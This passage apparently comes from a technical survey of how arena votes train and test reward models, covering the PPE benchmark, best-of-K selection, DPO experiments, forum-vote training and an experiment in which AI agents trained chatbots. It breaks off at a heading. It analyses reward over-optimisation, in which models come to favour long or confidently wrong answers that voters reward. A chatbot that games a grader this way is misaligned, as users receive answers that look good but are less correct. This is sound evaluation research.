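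None of these studies measures the kind of flattery that matters most for correctness, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. An answer's tone doesn't show whether it corrects the mistake. Measuring this flattery would require battles in which the prompt contains a false claim that one answer corrects and the other accepts. The releases that include text probably contain such battles, but someone would have to find them and check the claims.

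### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied battles between chatbots that had stayed the same because the vendor had fixed the version or the weights were public. Arena's battle log contains 1,260,967 such votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

The share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of unchanged chatbots it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

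Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise in the share of votes rejecting both answers. The rise was nearly as large after Chen, Zheng and Zhu controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. It also continued between changes to the site's interface. The arrival of new voters does not fully explain it either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters who could be tracked for at least a month. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these voters may be several people. Voters who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

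A typical chatbot in the battles of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. The most likely explanation is that people grew used to better chatbots. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cannot tell whether voters expected more or read more closely. This matters for reward models because closer reading would put more weight on accuracy, while higher expectations alone might not.

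In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes, which pick one answer over the other, stayed at about 66.5% even as "both bad" votes became more common. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from decisive votes, so a developer can probably combine votes from different months without teaching it contradictory rankings.

Voters' reasons may have changed even though the share stayed flat. If stronger chatbots were both more accurate and better at formatting, voters could have switched from judging layout to judging facts without changing how often those chatbots won. The battle log can't be used to check this because it contains no text.

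The extra "both bad" votes also replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed steady. When both answers were poor, voters in 2024 were more likely than voters in 2023 to reject both instead of picking one. A reward model trained on the older votes therefore learns to rank some pairs of answers that later voters would have rated "both bad".

The problem is greater for a reward model that uses "both bad" votes to set a minimum acceptable score, as the formula from Frick and colleagues allows. Votes from 2023 would set that minimum too low for users in 2024, and a mix of votes from both years would set it in between. The choice model of Fradkin and colleagues has the same problem because it pools votes from 2024 and 2025 and lets the appeal of "both bad" vary with the prompt but not with the date.

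Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a correction for the rise in "both bad" votes over time. For each chatbot, they estimated each month's rise from battles between other chatbots, then subtracted it from that chatbot's results. Across eighteen chatbots, this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could correct training votes in the same way, but would need votes on the same unchanged chatbots over the whole period, and Arena has retired most of its older models.

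## Tests of reward models on held-out votes and checkable answers

A reward model trained on votes learns some mixture of voters' preferences for accurate answers and for long ones. Developers can find out what the mixture is in two ways before they use the model to train a chatbot.

One test of a reward model uses votes held back from training and counts how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the voter preferred, which is its vote accuracy. The other uses answers that a program can check, pairs right ones with wrong ones, and counts how often the right one gets the higher score, which is the model's correctness accuracy. Guessing gives 50% on either test.

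Recognising the stronger chatbot's writing helps a reward model predict votes, but it doesn't help in a correctness test where both answers come from the same chatbot. Voters also disagree with one another, while a program that checks answers gives the same result every time.

### How PPE was built

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced both tests, together named Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their team shares members with the group that runs the arena and with the team behind *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*.

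For the vote test, the researchers drew 50,000 battles between 20 leading chatbots, sampling so that each chatbot appeared about equally often. They favoured chatbots that had already been trained on preferences, expecting their answers to be harder for a reward model to judge. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then kept 16,038 of the remaining battles. Just over half of the prompts are in English. Vote accuracy excludes ties, so it is calculated from fewer than 16,038 votes.

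The correctness test uses questions from five existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it covers | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge, multiple choice | the chosen letter |
| MATH | competition mathematics | whether the final answer equals the known one |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, multiple choice | the chosen letter |
| MBPP-Plus | short Python functions | unit tests |
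| IFEval | explicit instructions, such as a word limit | whether the answer obeys them |

Four chatbots (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini) answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark, 32 times per question. Frick and colleagues dropped questions that a chatbot always got right or always got wrong, since no reward model could do better than picking one of those answers at random. They also dropped most of those it got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. That left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

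The researchers drew five pairs from each prompt's 32 answers, each with one right and one wrong answer, for about 12,800 pairs in total. The wrong answers contain the chatbots' own mistakes. Some other tests insert errors into good answers, and a reward model may learn to detect signs of the insertion.

The team adjusted the prompts to ask the chatbots to reason step by step. On MBPP-Plus, they also asked for comments explaining each part of the code, because some chatbots' programs were otherwise almost identical.

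### The scores in 2024

These are the results for the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues also used to train chatbots, and for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Reward model | Vote accuracy | Correctness accuracy | MATH | GPQA | Code | Trained on arena votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 79% | 59% | 68% | unclear |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 71% | 55% | 62% | unclear |
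| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 70% | 57% | 52% | no |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 73% | 55% | 44% | unclear |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 70% | 57% | 58% | unclear |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 71% | 57% | 54% | apparently not |
| *Longer answer wins* | 59.8% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 31% | – |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 65% | 57% | 49% | no |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 68% | 55% | 74% | unclear |
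| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 63% | 53% | 59% | no |

None of the nine reward models is known to have been trained on arena votes, so the table shows how well models trained on other labels, mostly preferences, predict arena votes and correctness.

Athene-RM-70B led on both tests. Four people worked on both PPE and Athene, but programs set the correctness labels, which leaves little room for favouritism. Athene scored a weak 59% on GPQA, though no other reward model in the table did better. The labels may partly explain the low scores, because a chatbot that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Some GPQA answers labelled correct therefore rest on bad reasoning, and a reward model loses credit for marking them down.

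The length rule's results are the clearest sign that the two tests measure different things. The rule predicted votes better than three of the nine reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but it did worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code it scored 31%, meaning that the wrong program was at least as long as the right one in 69% of pairs.

Frick and colleagues also scored the models on battles that the shorter answer had won. Starling-RM-34B, trained on rankings by GPT-4, fell from 62.9% overall to 39% on these battles, which means that much of its success came from favouring long answers. Athene-RM-70B fell to 56%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rose to 63%, the highest of any model on this subset. Its overall score was low partly because it made little use of length, which made it worse at predicting votes but probably better for training.

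Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was even worse than Nemotron at predicting votes, but it ranked second of the nine on correctness and first on code. It was trained on OffsetBias data, which pairs well-written answers that are wrong or off topic with better ones. Training on these pairs seems to have made this 8-billion-parameter model better at judging correctness than most of the others.

Across the nine reward models, vote accuracy and correctness accuracy have a correlation of about 0.7, but this depends on the best and worst models. Among the other seven, the correlation is slightly negative, so a developer choosing between two of them would learn almost nothing about correctness from their vote accuracy.

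### Picking one answer out of 32

Best-of-K selection is closer to how developers use a reward model than judging single pairs is. Frick and colleagues ran it for each K from 1 to 32 and recorded how often the selected answer was correct. Plotting this share against K gives a best-of-K curve. At K = 1 the pick is random. At K = 32 a perfect selector would reach 100%, because every question has at least one correct answer among its 32.

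Athene-RM-70B scored between 61% and 68% at K = 32, depending on which chatbot wrote the answers. It failed to pick a third or more of the available correct answers.

Several other curves peaked early and then fell. On Claude 3 Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B-Reward averaged 56.5% at its best points across the five benchmarks and 46.2% at K = 32. On Llama-3-8B's answers, the length rule fell from 44.8% to 31.7%. A curve's peak can never be lower than its end, so a gap of two points, like the one for Athene-RM-70B on Gemma's answers, may be chance, but a gap of ten points is hard to explain that way.

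Frick and colleagues single out code as the benchmark where many reward models over-optimised. This may be because some models often scored wrong programs above right ones. InternLM2-7B-Reward gave the right program the higher score in only 44% of pairs, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in 49%. If a reward model tends to score wrong programs higher, giving it more programs to choose from will usually make its choice worse, possibly with no early gain. Gui and colleagues' later tests are consistent with this explanation, since quality fell with a larger search only on code.

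A high pairwise score doesn't rule out bad selection either. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out the most that a selector with a given score could lose. If it orders a share A of all pairs correctly, its worst possible loss is

(1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2,

where 1 means picking the worst option every time. With 32 answers there are 496 pairs, so any accuracy below 99.8% guarantees nothing about the pick.

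A single badly overrated answer can make a reward model pick a wrong answer even when it orders most pairs correctly. Suppose 8 of 32 answers are correct, and the model ranks them all properly except for one wrong answer, which it puts first. It has still ordered 96% of the pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. This is a worst case, and real scoring errors are more spread out.

### Scores on the same tests in 2026

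Researchers still use PPE, and some report its two halves separately. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about twenty models, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several judges that write out their reasoning. The last two rows below come from *Beyond Length Scaling*, and the rest come from *Diffusion Reward Models*.

| Model | Vote accuracy | Correctness accuracy | Trained on arena votes? |
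|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% | unclear |
| GPT-4o as LLM judge | 67.7% | 67.1% | unclear |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | 67.3% | 69.2% | unclear |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 64.7% | 59.8% | unclear |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.2% | 63.2% | no |
| DRM-Pref-8B | 63.0% | 62.5% | apparently not |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 62.5% | 63.8% | apparently not |
| RubricRM-8B | 64.9% | 60.4% | unclear |
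| FARE-8B | 59.6% | 63.3% | unclear |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores well above the other reward models. It beats Athene-RM-70B's 2024 scores by four points on votes and six on correctness, with about a ninth of the parameters. Most of the other reward models that Wang, He and colleagues compared still score between 59% and 65% on both tests.

The two tests can also rank models in opposite orders. RubricRM-8B is five points better than FARE-8B at predicting votes but three points worse at picking correct answers.

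Zhang and colleagues found a likely cause of such differences among judges that reason in writing. They trained one version of a judge to go through many criteria, such as clarity and tone, and another to solve the problem before judging. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks, including PPE, after supervised training on 9,000 examples.

| Training | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
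| Ordinary reasoning | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Many criteria | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Solve first | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| Many criteria for preference data, solve first for correctness data | 70.0% | 73.5% |

Checking more criteria improved results on preferences but worsened them on correctness, while solving the problem first had the opposite effect. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the mixed version to 72.6% and 78.7%. None of the mixed version's five training sets is an arena release. Most of the differences in the table are only a point or two, but the pattern makes sense, since a judge that has already worked out that the answer is £80 is less likely to accept a well-presented answer of £75.

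The instructions given to an LLM judge have a similar effect. In Frick and colleagues' 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86% on MATH with instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 63% with those from the AlpacaEval benchmark, but its accuracy at predicting votes differed by only two points.

Newer chatbots are stronger judges. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, which Google has since superseded, scored 76.4% overall on PPE, compared with 64.8% for their own best model.

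For some models, best-of-K accuracy has also risen with K. Wang, He and colleagues' DRM-Multi-8B produces a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The share of correct answers it picked rose from 51.2% at K = 2 to 57.4% at K = 16 and 57.6% at K = 32, so accuracy leveled off but did not fall. When the researchers set aside the 30% of questions on which the model's choice was most uncertain, its score on MATH rose from 51% to 57%. Flagging uncertain choices is useful because developers can send those questions to a slower check.

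The highest scores warrant some caution because PPE has been public since 2024, and Frick and colleagues acknowledge that its contents could leak into training data. This has happened with RewardBench, an older test of reward models, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) leaves out of one of its averages because of known contamination.

### Arena's own reward model

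Arena's private reward model provides the most direct evidence about arena votes. It is a version of Qwen3-32B trained on more than five million preference pairs, presumably from Arena's own site. *DualEval*, by Li and colleagues, compares it with the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on held-out decisive votes.

| Prompts | Votes | Arena's reward model | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
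| Mathematics | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 72% | 66% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74% | 60% |

The samples are small enough that chance could move the first three figures for Arena's model by about six points in either direction and the last by about four. The model's mathematics score is too far above its other scores to be luck, but the differences among the other three could be.

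Across all 891 votes, Arena's model predicts 75% correctly and Skywork 62%. Arena's model is also four times as large, so the gap doesn't isolate the value of training on arena votes. The published scores don't show why Skywork does nine points worse here than on PPE's votes, where it scores 70.6%. The newer votes may be harder to predict, since chatbots have become more alike in quality. The prompts also differ, because Li and colleagues had a language model select prompts that clearly belonged to each domain. Another possibility is that Skywork's training data overlaps with PPE.

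To test whether reward tracks correctness, Li and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by their reward on a set of arena prompts and separately by their correctness on benchmark questions with known answers. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared the benchmark ranking with Arena's public leaderboards, which are based on real votes.

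| Ranking compared with benchmark correctness | Coding | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's reward model | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Arena's public leaderboards | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Skywork | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Arena's reward model agrees with the benchmarks about as well as the votes do. So at least in coding and specialist knowledge, the model seems to have lost little of the votes' information about which chatbots are reliable. Both could differ from the benchmarks because voters like certain styles, but also because the questions are different. A chatbot can be better at repairing a software project than at answering a casual coding question, or the reverse.

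Mathematics has the highest vote accuracy but the lowest rank correlation. With only 18 chatbots, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the order of the three domains may be due to chance.

A reward model's success at ranking chatbots is also weak evidence that it can judge single answers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest vote accuracy in PPE's tests, at 56.6%, yet its ranking of the 20 chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from votes. Errors on individual answers largely cancel out over thousands of battles, but not when a reward model picks one of sixteen answers to a medical question. Li and colleagues collected only one answer per chatbot and question, so their data can't show how well Arena's model would do at that task.

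To combine the two kinds of evidence, DualEval gives each chatbot an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and takes the chance of a good answer to be

σ(a(θ − b)).

A sharp question separates chatbots whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below. The method fits one set of abilities to both benchmark results and comparisons of reward scores. The combined ranking has a correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the benchmark ranking, largely because the benchmark results are part of the fit.

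Li and colleagues tested how much the order of the chatbots changed when they replaced Arena's reward model with Skywork. In coding and mathematics, where the fit included benchmark results, the order hardly changed, and the two versions had correlations of 0.96 and 0.99. Everyday requests had no checkable answers to include, and the correlation was only 0.25, so the order of the chatbots on these requests depends heavily on which reward model is used.

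### Learning from forum votes at scale

Readers of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also vote answers up or down. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 15 million pairs of answers, each pair to the same question, and treated the answer with more net votes as the winner. They trained reward models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, in one pass through the data. This large-scale training used no arena votes, but it shows how more preference data and larger models can affect correctness.

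The outcome depended on the kind of test.

- When the losing answer contained a planted error or was well written but off topic, models of every size improved steadily with more data.
- On checkable questions in mathematics, code and general knowledge, the larger models improved on more of the benchmarks, and the smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On tests of subjective preference, which included PPE's arena votes, no size showed a clear trend.

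The results on checkable questions support the argument that larger models can learn more about correctness from votes. However, these results come from forum votes, which are better suited to learning correctness than arena votes. An answer on Stack Exchange can collect votes from many readers, some of whom have tried the solution, while a pair of answers in the public arena data usually has only one vote. With arena votes, the same improvement with model size might require far more votes or might not appear.

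Accuracy on the subjective tests stayed flat. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that as the models grew, the scores they gave answers depended less on style, while some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers. A reward model can therefore get better at recognising correct answers without getting better at predicting arena votes, and a developer who tracked only vote accuracy would conclude that the extra training had done nothing.

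In a smaller experiment comparing data sources, Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on both halves of PPE.

| Training votes | Vote accuracy | Correctness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |

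The Stack Exchange model was trained without arena votes, yet it predicted them better than seven of the nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' 2024 comparison. It did almost equally well whether its training pairs came from every subject or only from mathematics, which suggests that it learned some general features of a good answer. The tests again gave conflicting results for Reddit and Quora, as training on Reddit's votes led to better scores on correctness but much worse predictions of arena votes.

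### What limits vote accuracy

Reward models predicted votes with about 55% to 75% accuracy in nearly all of these results. Either the votes are too noisy or the models are too weak to predict them more accurately.

Repeated votes on the same pairs of answers would show how noisy the votes are. If 75% of voters would choose one answer in every pair, a perfect forecaster would predict 75% of votes correctly, while two random voters would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If voters agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the forecaster's highest possible accuracy equals the rate at which two voters agree. Knowing that rate therefore gives a range for the highest possible accuracy.

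Wang, He and colleagues report that annotators agreed about 63% of the time on Anthropic's preference data. That would put the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy on this data between 63% and about 75%. In HelpSteer2, where several annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4, even their correctness ratings differed by at least two points for 42% of the examples.

Nobody can do this calculation for the public arena data because pairs almost never repeat. The Berkeley students' agreement of 79% to 90% is not a good substitute. The students had looked up the facts, and one of the two chatbots was usually much stronger. Ordinary voters comparing two of today's best chatbots would surely agree less often.

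The ceiling on accuracy is at least as high as the best score any model has reached. On PPE's votes, that score is Skywork's 70.6%, if no test data leaked into its training data. If so, weak models were part of the problem in 2024, when the best reward model scored 66.6%. On Li and colleagues' newer votes, Skywork's 62% is at least 13 points below the ceiling, because Arena's model scored that much higher.

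Noise probably accounts for much of the remaining error. In 2024, Frick and colleagues combined several LLM judges and correctly predicted 68.6% of the votes, less than one percentage point more than the best single judge. Combining the judges should have helped more if their mistakes were unrelated. Unpredictable votes could explain the small gain, but so could weaknesses that all the judges share. In the Kaggle competition, the small improvement over assigning every outcome the same probability also suggests that many votes are close to unpredictable.

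The mathematics results distinguish the two explanations better than the overall scores do. Votes on mathematics prompts should depend less on taste, and strong models do predict them better. The pooled judges' score rose from 68.6% to 73.6% on these prompts, and Arena's own model reached 88% on its small sample. The clearer votes didn't help ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a weaker model that couldn't follow the mathematics, and its score fell from 60.6% to 59.3%.

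Noise also makes reward models look worse than they are. Suppose that a quarter of votes, at random, go against what most people would choose. A model that agrees with the majority on a share t of pairs then has a vote accuracy of

0.75t + 0.25(1 − t).

If a quarter of votes go against the majority, Athene-RM-70B's score of 66.6% on votes would correspond to agreeing with the majority 83% of the time, and Skywork's 70.6% to 91%. The quarter is an assumption, but with any similar figure, 67% on votes and 69% on checkable answers represent quite different levels of performance, because only the checkable answers allow a score near 100%.

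A reward model can learn to predict mistakes that many voters share, so these mistakes are not noise in this sense. In Jung and colleagues' mathematics battles, voters chose the right answer over a wrong one about 74% of the time, so a reward model that always scored the right answer higher would predict only about 74% of the votes. To predict more, it would have to learn when voters choose the wrong answer and score that answer higher in those cases.

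## Experiments that train chatbots on arena preferences

The tests described so far used existing answers. To find out how a reward model changes a chatbot's answers, researchers have to train a chatbot with it and examine what the chatbot writes afterward. That takes a training run for each reward model and, if users do the judging, thousands of new votes.

### Nine reward models and one chatbot

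In September 2024, Frick and colleagues tested whether PPE's scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Meta's chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had arena users vote on the results.

The 8,000 training prompts included 7,000 from arena users and 1,000 MMLU-Pro and MATH questions that are not in PPE. The original chatbot wrote 16 answers to every prompt, with varying randomness to make the answers differ, and each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one, and an answer from a random position in the ranking became the rejected one. The position was the same for all nine reward models, so their training sets differed only because they ranked the answers differently.

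If a reward model badly overrates a wrong answer, that answer goes into the training data as one to imitate.

The nine copies then went through DPO, whose loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(τ × [ln(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the probability the chatbot in training assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it, and τ sets how far the chatbot has to move to fit a preference pair. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the change in an answer's log-probability in place of its reward. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69.

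This experiment set τ to 0.1. At that value, cutting the loss to 0.31 means making the chosen answer about 22,000 times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was before. In a 300-token answer, this takes an average increase of only about 3% in the probability of each token. A chatbot can achieve this by slightly but consistently favoring certain ways of answering, without learning any new facts.

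The nine trained chatbots and three unmodified Llama models were entered in the arena anonymously and paired only with one another. Users cast 12,190 votes in six days, and each chatbot appeared in about 2,030 of them.

| Chatbot | Arena score | Gain over the original | Gain with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, unmodified | 1228 | +50 | +52 |
| Trained with Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | +38 | +32 |
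| Trained with Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | +31 | +26 |
| Trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | +26 | +24 |
| Trained with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | +22 | +20 |
| Trained with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | +11 | +8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the original | 1178 | – | – |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | −2 | −6 |
| Trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | −5 | −7 |
| Trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | −5 | −7 |
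| Trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | −6 | −7 |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The top four reward models clearly helped, ArmoRM's gain could be due to chance, and the last four produced no gain.

A lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of votes against the original chatbot. This modest lead closes three quarters of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The small chatbot probably learned to produce its better answers more often, since training on 8,000 pairs of its own answers can hardly have taught it three quarters of what the large one knows. Some of those answers will be better because their reasoning is right, and others because they read well.

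After style control, 32 points of the 38-point gain remain, so longer answers and more bullet points don't explain most of it. The gain could still come from tone, completeness or anything else the adjustment doesn't control for.

### What predicted the gains

Among PPE's measures, vote accuracy best predicted the final arena scores. Frick and colleagues say correctness accuracy did less well because correctness and human preference "do not necessarily align". The published scores give correlations with the final arena scores of about 0.71 for vote accuracy and 0.60 for correctness accuracy, but with nine reward models, that difference could easily be chance. Without Athene-RM-70B, which did best at everything, the correlations fall to about 0.55 and 0.33.

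Some results fit neither measure. OffsetBias was second worst of the nine at predicting votes, yet the chatbot trained with it gained 22 points. InternLM2-20B-Reward was better at picking correct answers than the smaller InternLM2 model and only slightly worse at predicting votes. But the chatbot trained with it did not improve, while the one trained with the smaller model gained 26 points.

How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no connection with how well training with it worked. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked PPE's 20 chatbots nearly perfectly, but training with it brought no improvement. This makes sense because all the answers it labeled for training came from one chatbot.

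The strongest correlation, 0.80, was with a reward model's accuracy at predicting votes in its weaker categories of prompt. Frick and colleagues suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak. That fits the theory, but they compared dozens of measures against only nine outcomes, so the strongest correlation will be partly due to luck.

A larger limitation is that arena users were the final judges, so the experiment measured whether training on a reward model's labels wins votes, not whether it makes answers more correct. If a reward model tends to favor confident mistakes, as voters do, a chatbot trained with it will make more of them, and voters will reward it for doing so. Testing the nine finished chatbots on mathematics questions with known answers would have shown whether the 38-point gain came with more, fewer or the same number of correct answers.

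The experiment was also an easy test of the reward models, because the pairs were fixed before training began. The chatbot could not try new kinds of answer during training and learn to produce the ones the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may cause more over-optimisation, and that their results apply to one base model and one training method. In addition, none of the nine reward models is known to have been trained on arena votes.

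### When test scores carry over to training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether a reward model's score on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, predicts how well the model works in practice. They judged the results of training mainly by checkable answers. The benchmark usually shows a reward model one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. It covers factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas, and most of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users.

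A reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how well it performs in best-of-K selection. An early version of Tulu 3, an open chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, programming and factual recall, among other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selections was 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor, though the benchmark predicted results less well on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

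The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same early Tulu chatbot with 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tasks, most of which have checkable answers. The chatbot started at 54.1. Training it with DPO, on preference data that many of the reward models had also learned from, raised its average to 60.3, and the best reinforcement learning run scored slightly higher. But once a reward model reached a modest benchmark score, a higher score did not improve the chatbot. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result.

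Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the chatbot, even when both lines descended from the same Llama base model. They also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning run. Because of these mismatches, some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark barely improved the chatbot. Loosening the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot didn't make up for the loss.

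Selection closely resembles the test, because the reward model compares finished answers in both. In reinforcement learning the answers keep changing, and a reward model trained on little writing like this chatbot's may score them less reliably. PPE's DPO experiment was closer to selection, since the reward models only labelled answers that the chatbot had already written. That may be why using a reward model from a different family did little harm there. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is from an unrelated family, helped, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, as the chatbot was, did not.

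A reward model trained on arena votes risks both mismatches, though Malik and colleagues did not test that case separately.

The results show that reinforcement learning on a learned reward can raise scores on checkable questions by a useful amount, but not how long the improvement lasts. The published figure for each reward model is from the best checkpoint found during training under several settings, so a run in which correctness rose and later collapsed would look the same as one in which it stayed high.

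### Fine-tuning on arena conversations

The study that measured how unevenly Arena samples its models also included a training experiment to find out how much a company gains from having a lot of arena data.

The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family and ran supervised fine-tuning on it three times. This method trains a model to imitate example answers and doesn't involve a reward model. The three runs used the same number of steps and the same batch size, but different shares of their data came from arena battles: 0% in one run, 30% in another and 70% in the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

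| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate more than doubled, even though the researchers did not try to tune the training. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by about two points at most. The researchers concluded that the gains are limited to arena-like prompts.

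The Arena-Hard result is large enough to take seriously, but the MMLU result can't support such a broad conclusion. A short round of fine-tuning rarely adds much general knowledge, so one would expect a flat MMLU score with almost any training data. A test of mathematics or code would have been more informative, as would a count of factual errors in the Arena-Hard answers. The small drop in the MMLU score is also hard to interpret. If arena data steadily damaged the model's knowledge, the drop would grow with the share of arena data, but it was larger at 30% than at 70%. Arena data also replaced other training data, including the mathematics and code, so the drop could come from removing that data.

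The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of votes. Fine-tuning on arena conversations exposes a model to arena users' questions, the languages and forms they use, and other chatbots' responses. This would help on Arena-Hard even if nobody had voted. It is also unclear whether the judge rewarded better reasoning or a more familiar style, since it compared whole answers instead of checking them against an answer key.

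### Ten AI agents and one base model

*RSI Arena* describes an experiment from autumn 2026 in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, let people use it and then received their votes. The agents, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chose the data, wrote the code and picked the final versions themselves. All ten started from the same NVIDIA base model with 30 billion parameters, which could continue a text but hadn't learned to answer questions or to stop writing.

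In Stage 1 the agents had six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time each. They trained on public data, and six of them included preference training. Visitors at a language-modelling conference and online then compared the finished chatbots, without knowing which was which, and 1,291 of their votes passed the organisers' checks. The researchers also ran 20 benchmarks. To put capability scores on one scale, they expressed each as a share of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own finished chatbot:

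progress = 100 × (score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score).

A chatbot's overall progress is its median over 12 benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation of several measures with the human ratings.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | chat answers, with an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | chat answers, with an LLM judge | 0.85 |
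| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.82 |
| Answer length | median length in the arena | 0.78 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| Overall progress | median of 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT 2026 | competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten chatbots, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance. The correlations are highest for benchmarks on which a language model judges chat answers, much as voters do, but the votes also correlate with scores on science and programming benchmarks that have checkable answers. Voters generally preferred more capable chatbots, and also wordier ones. The longer answer won 72% of all decisive votes.

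The low figure for AIME is weaker evidence against voters than it looks. The exam has only 30 problems, three of the chatbots solved none of them, and nine of the ten scored 20% or less. The tenth, trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 67% but placed eighth with voters, because it had learned to reason at great length before replying. In 8.6% of its arena answers, the reasoning used up all the available space and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Voters had good reason to mark it down for this.

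### What the agents did with the votes

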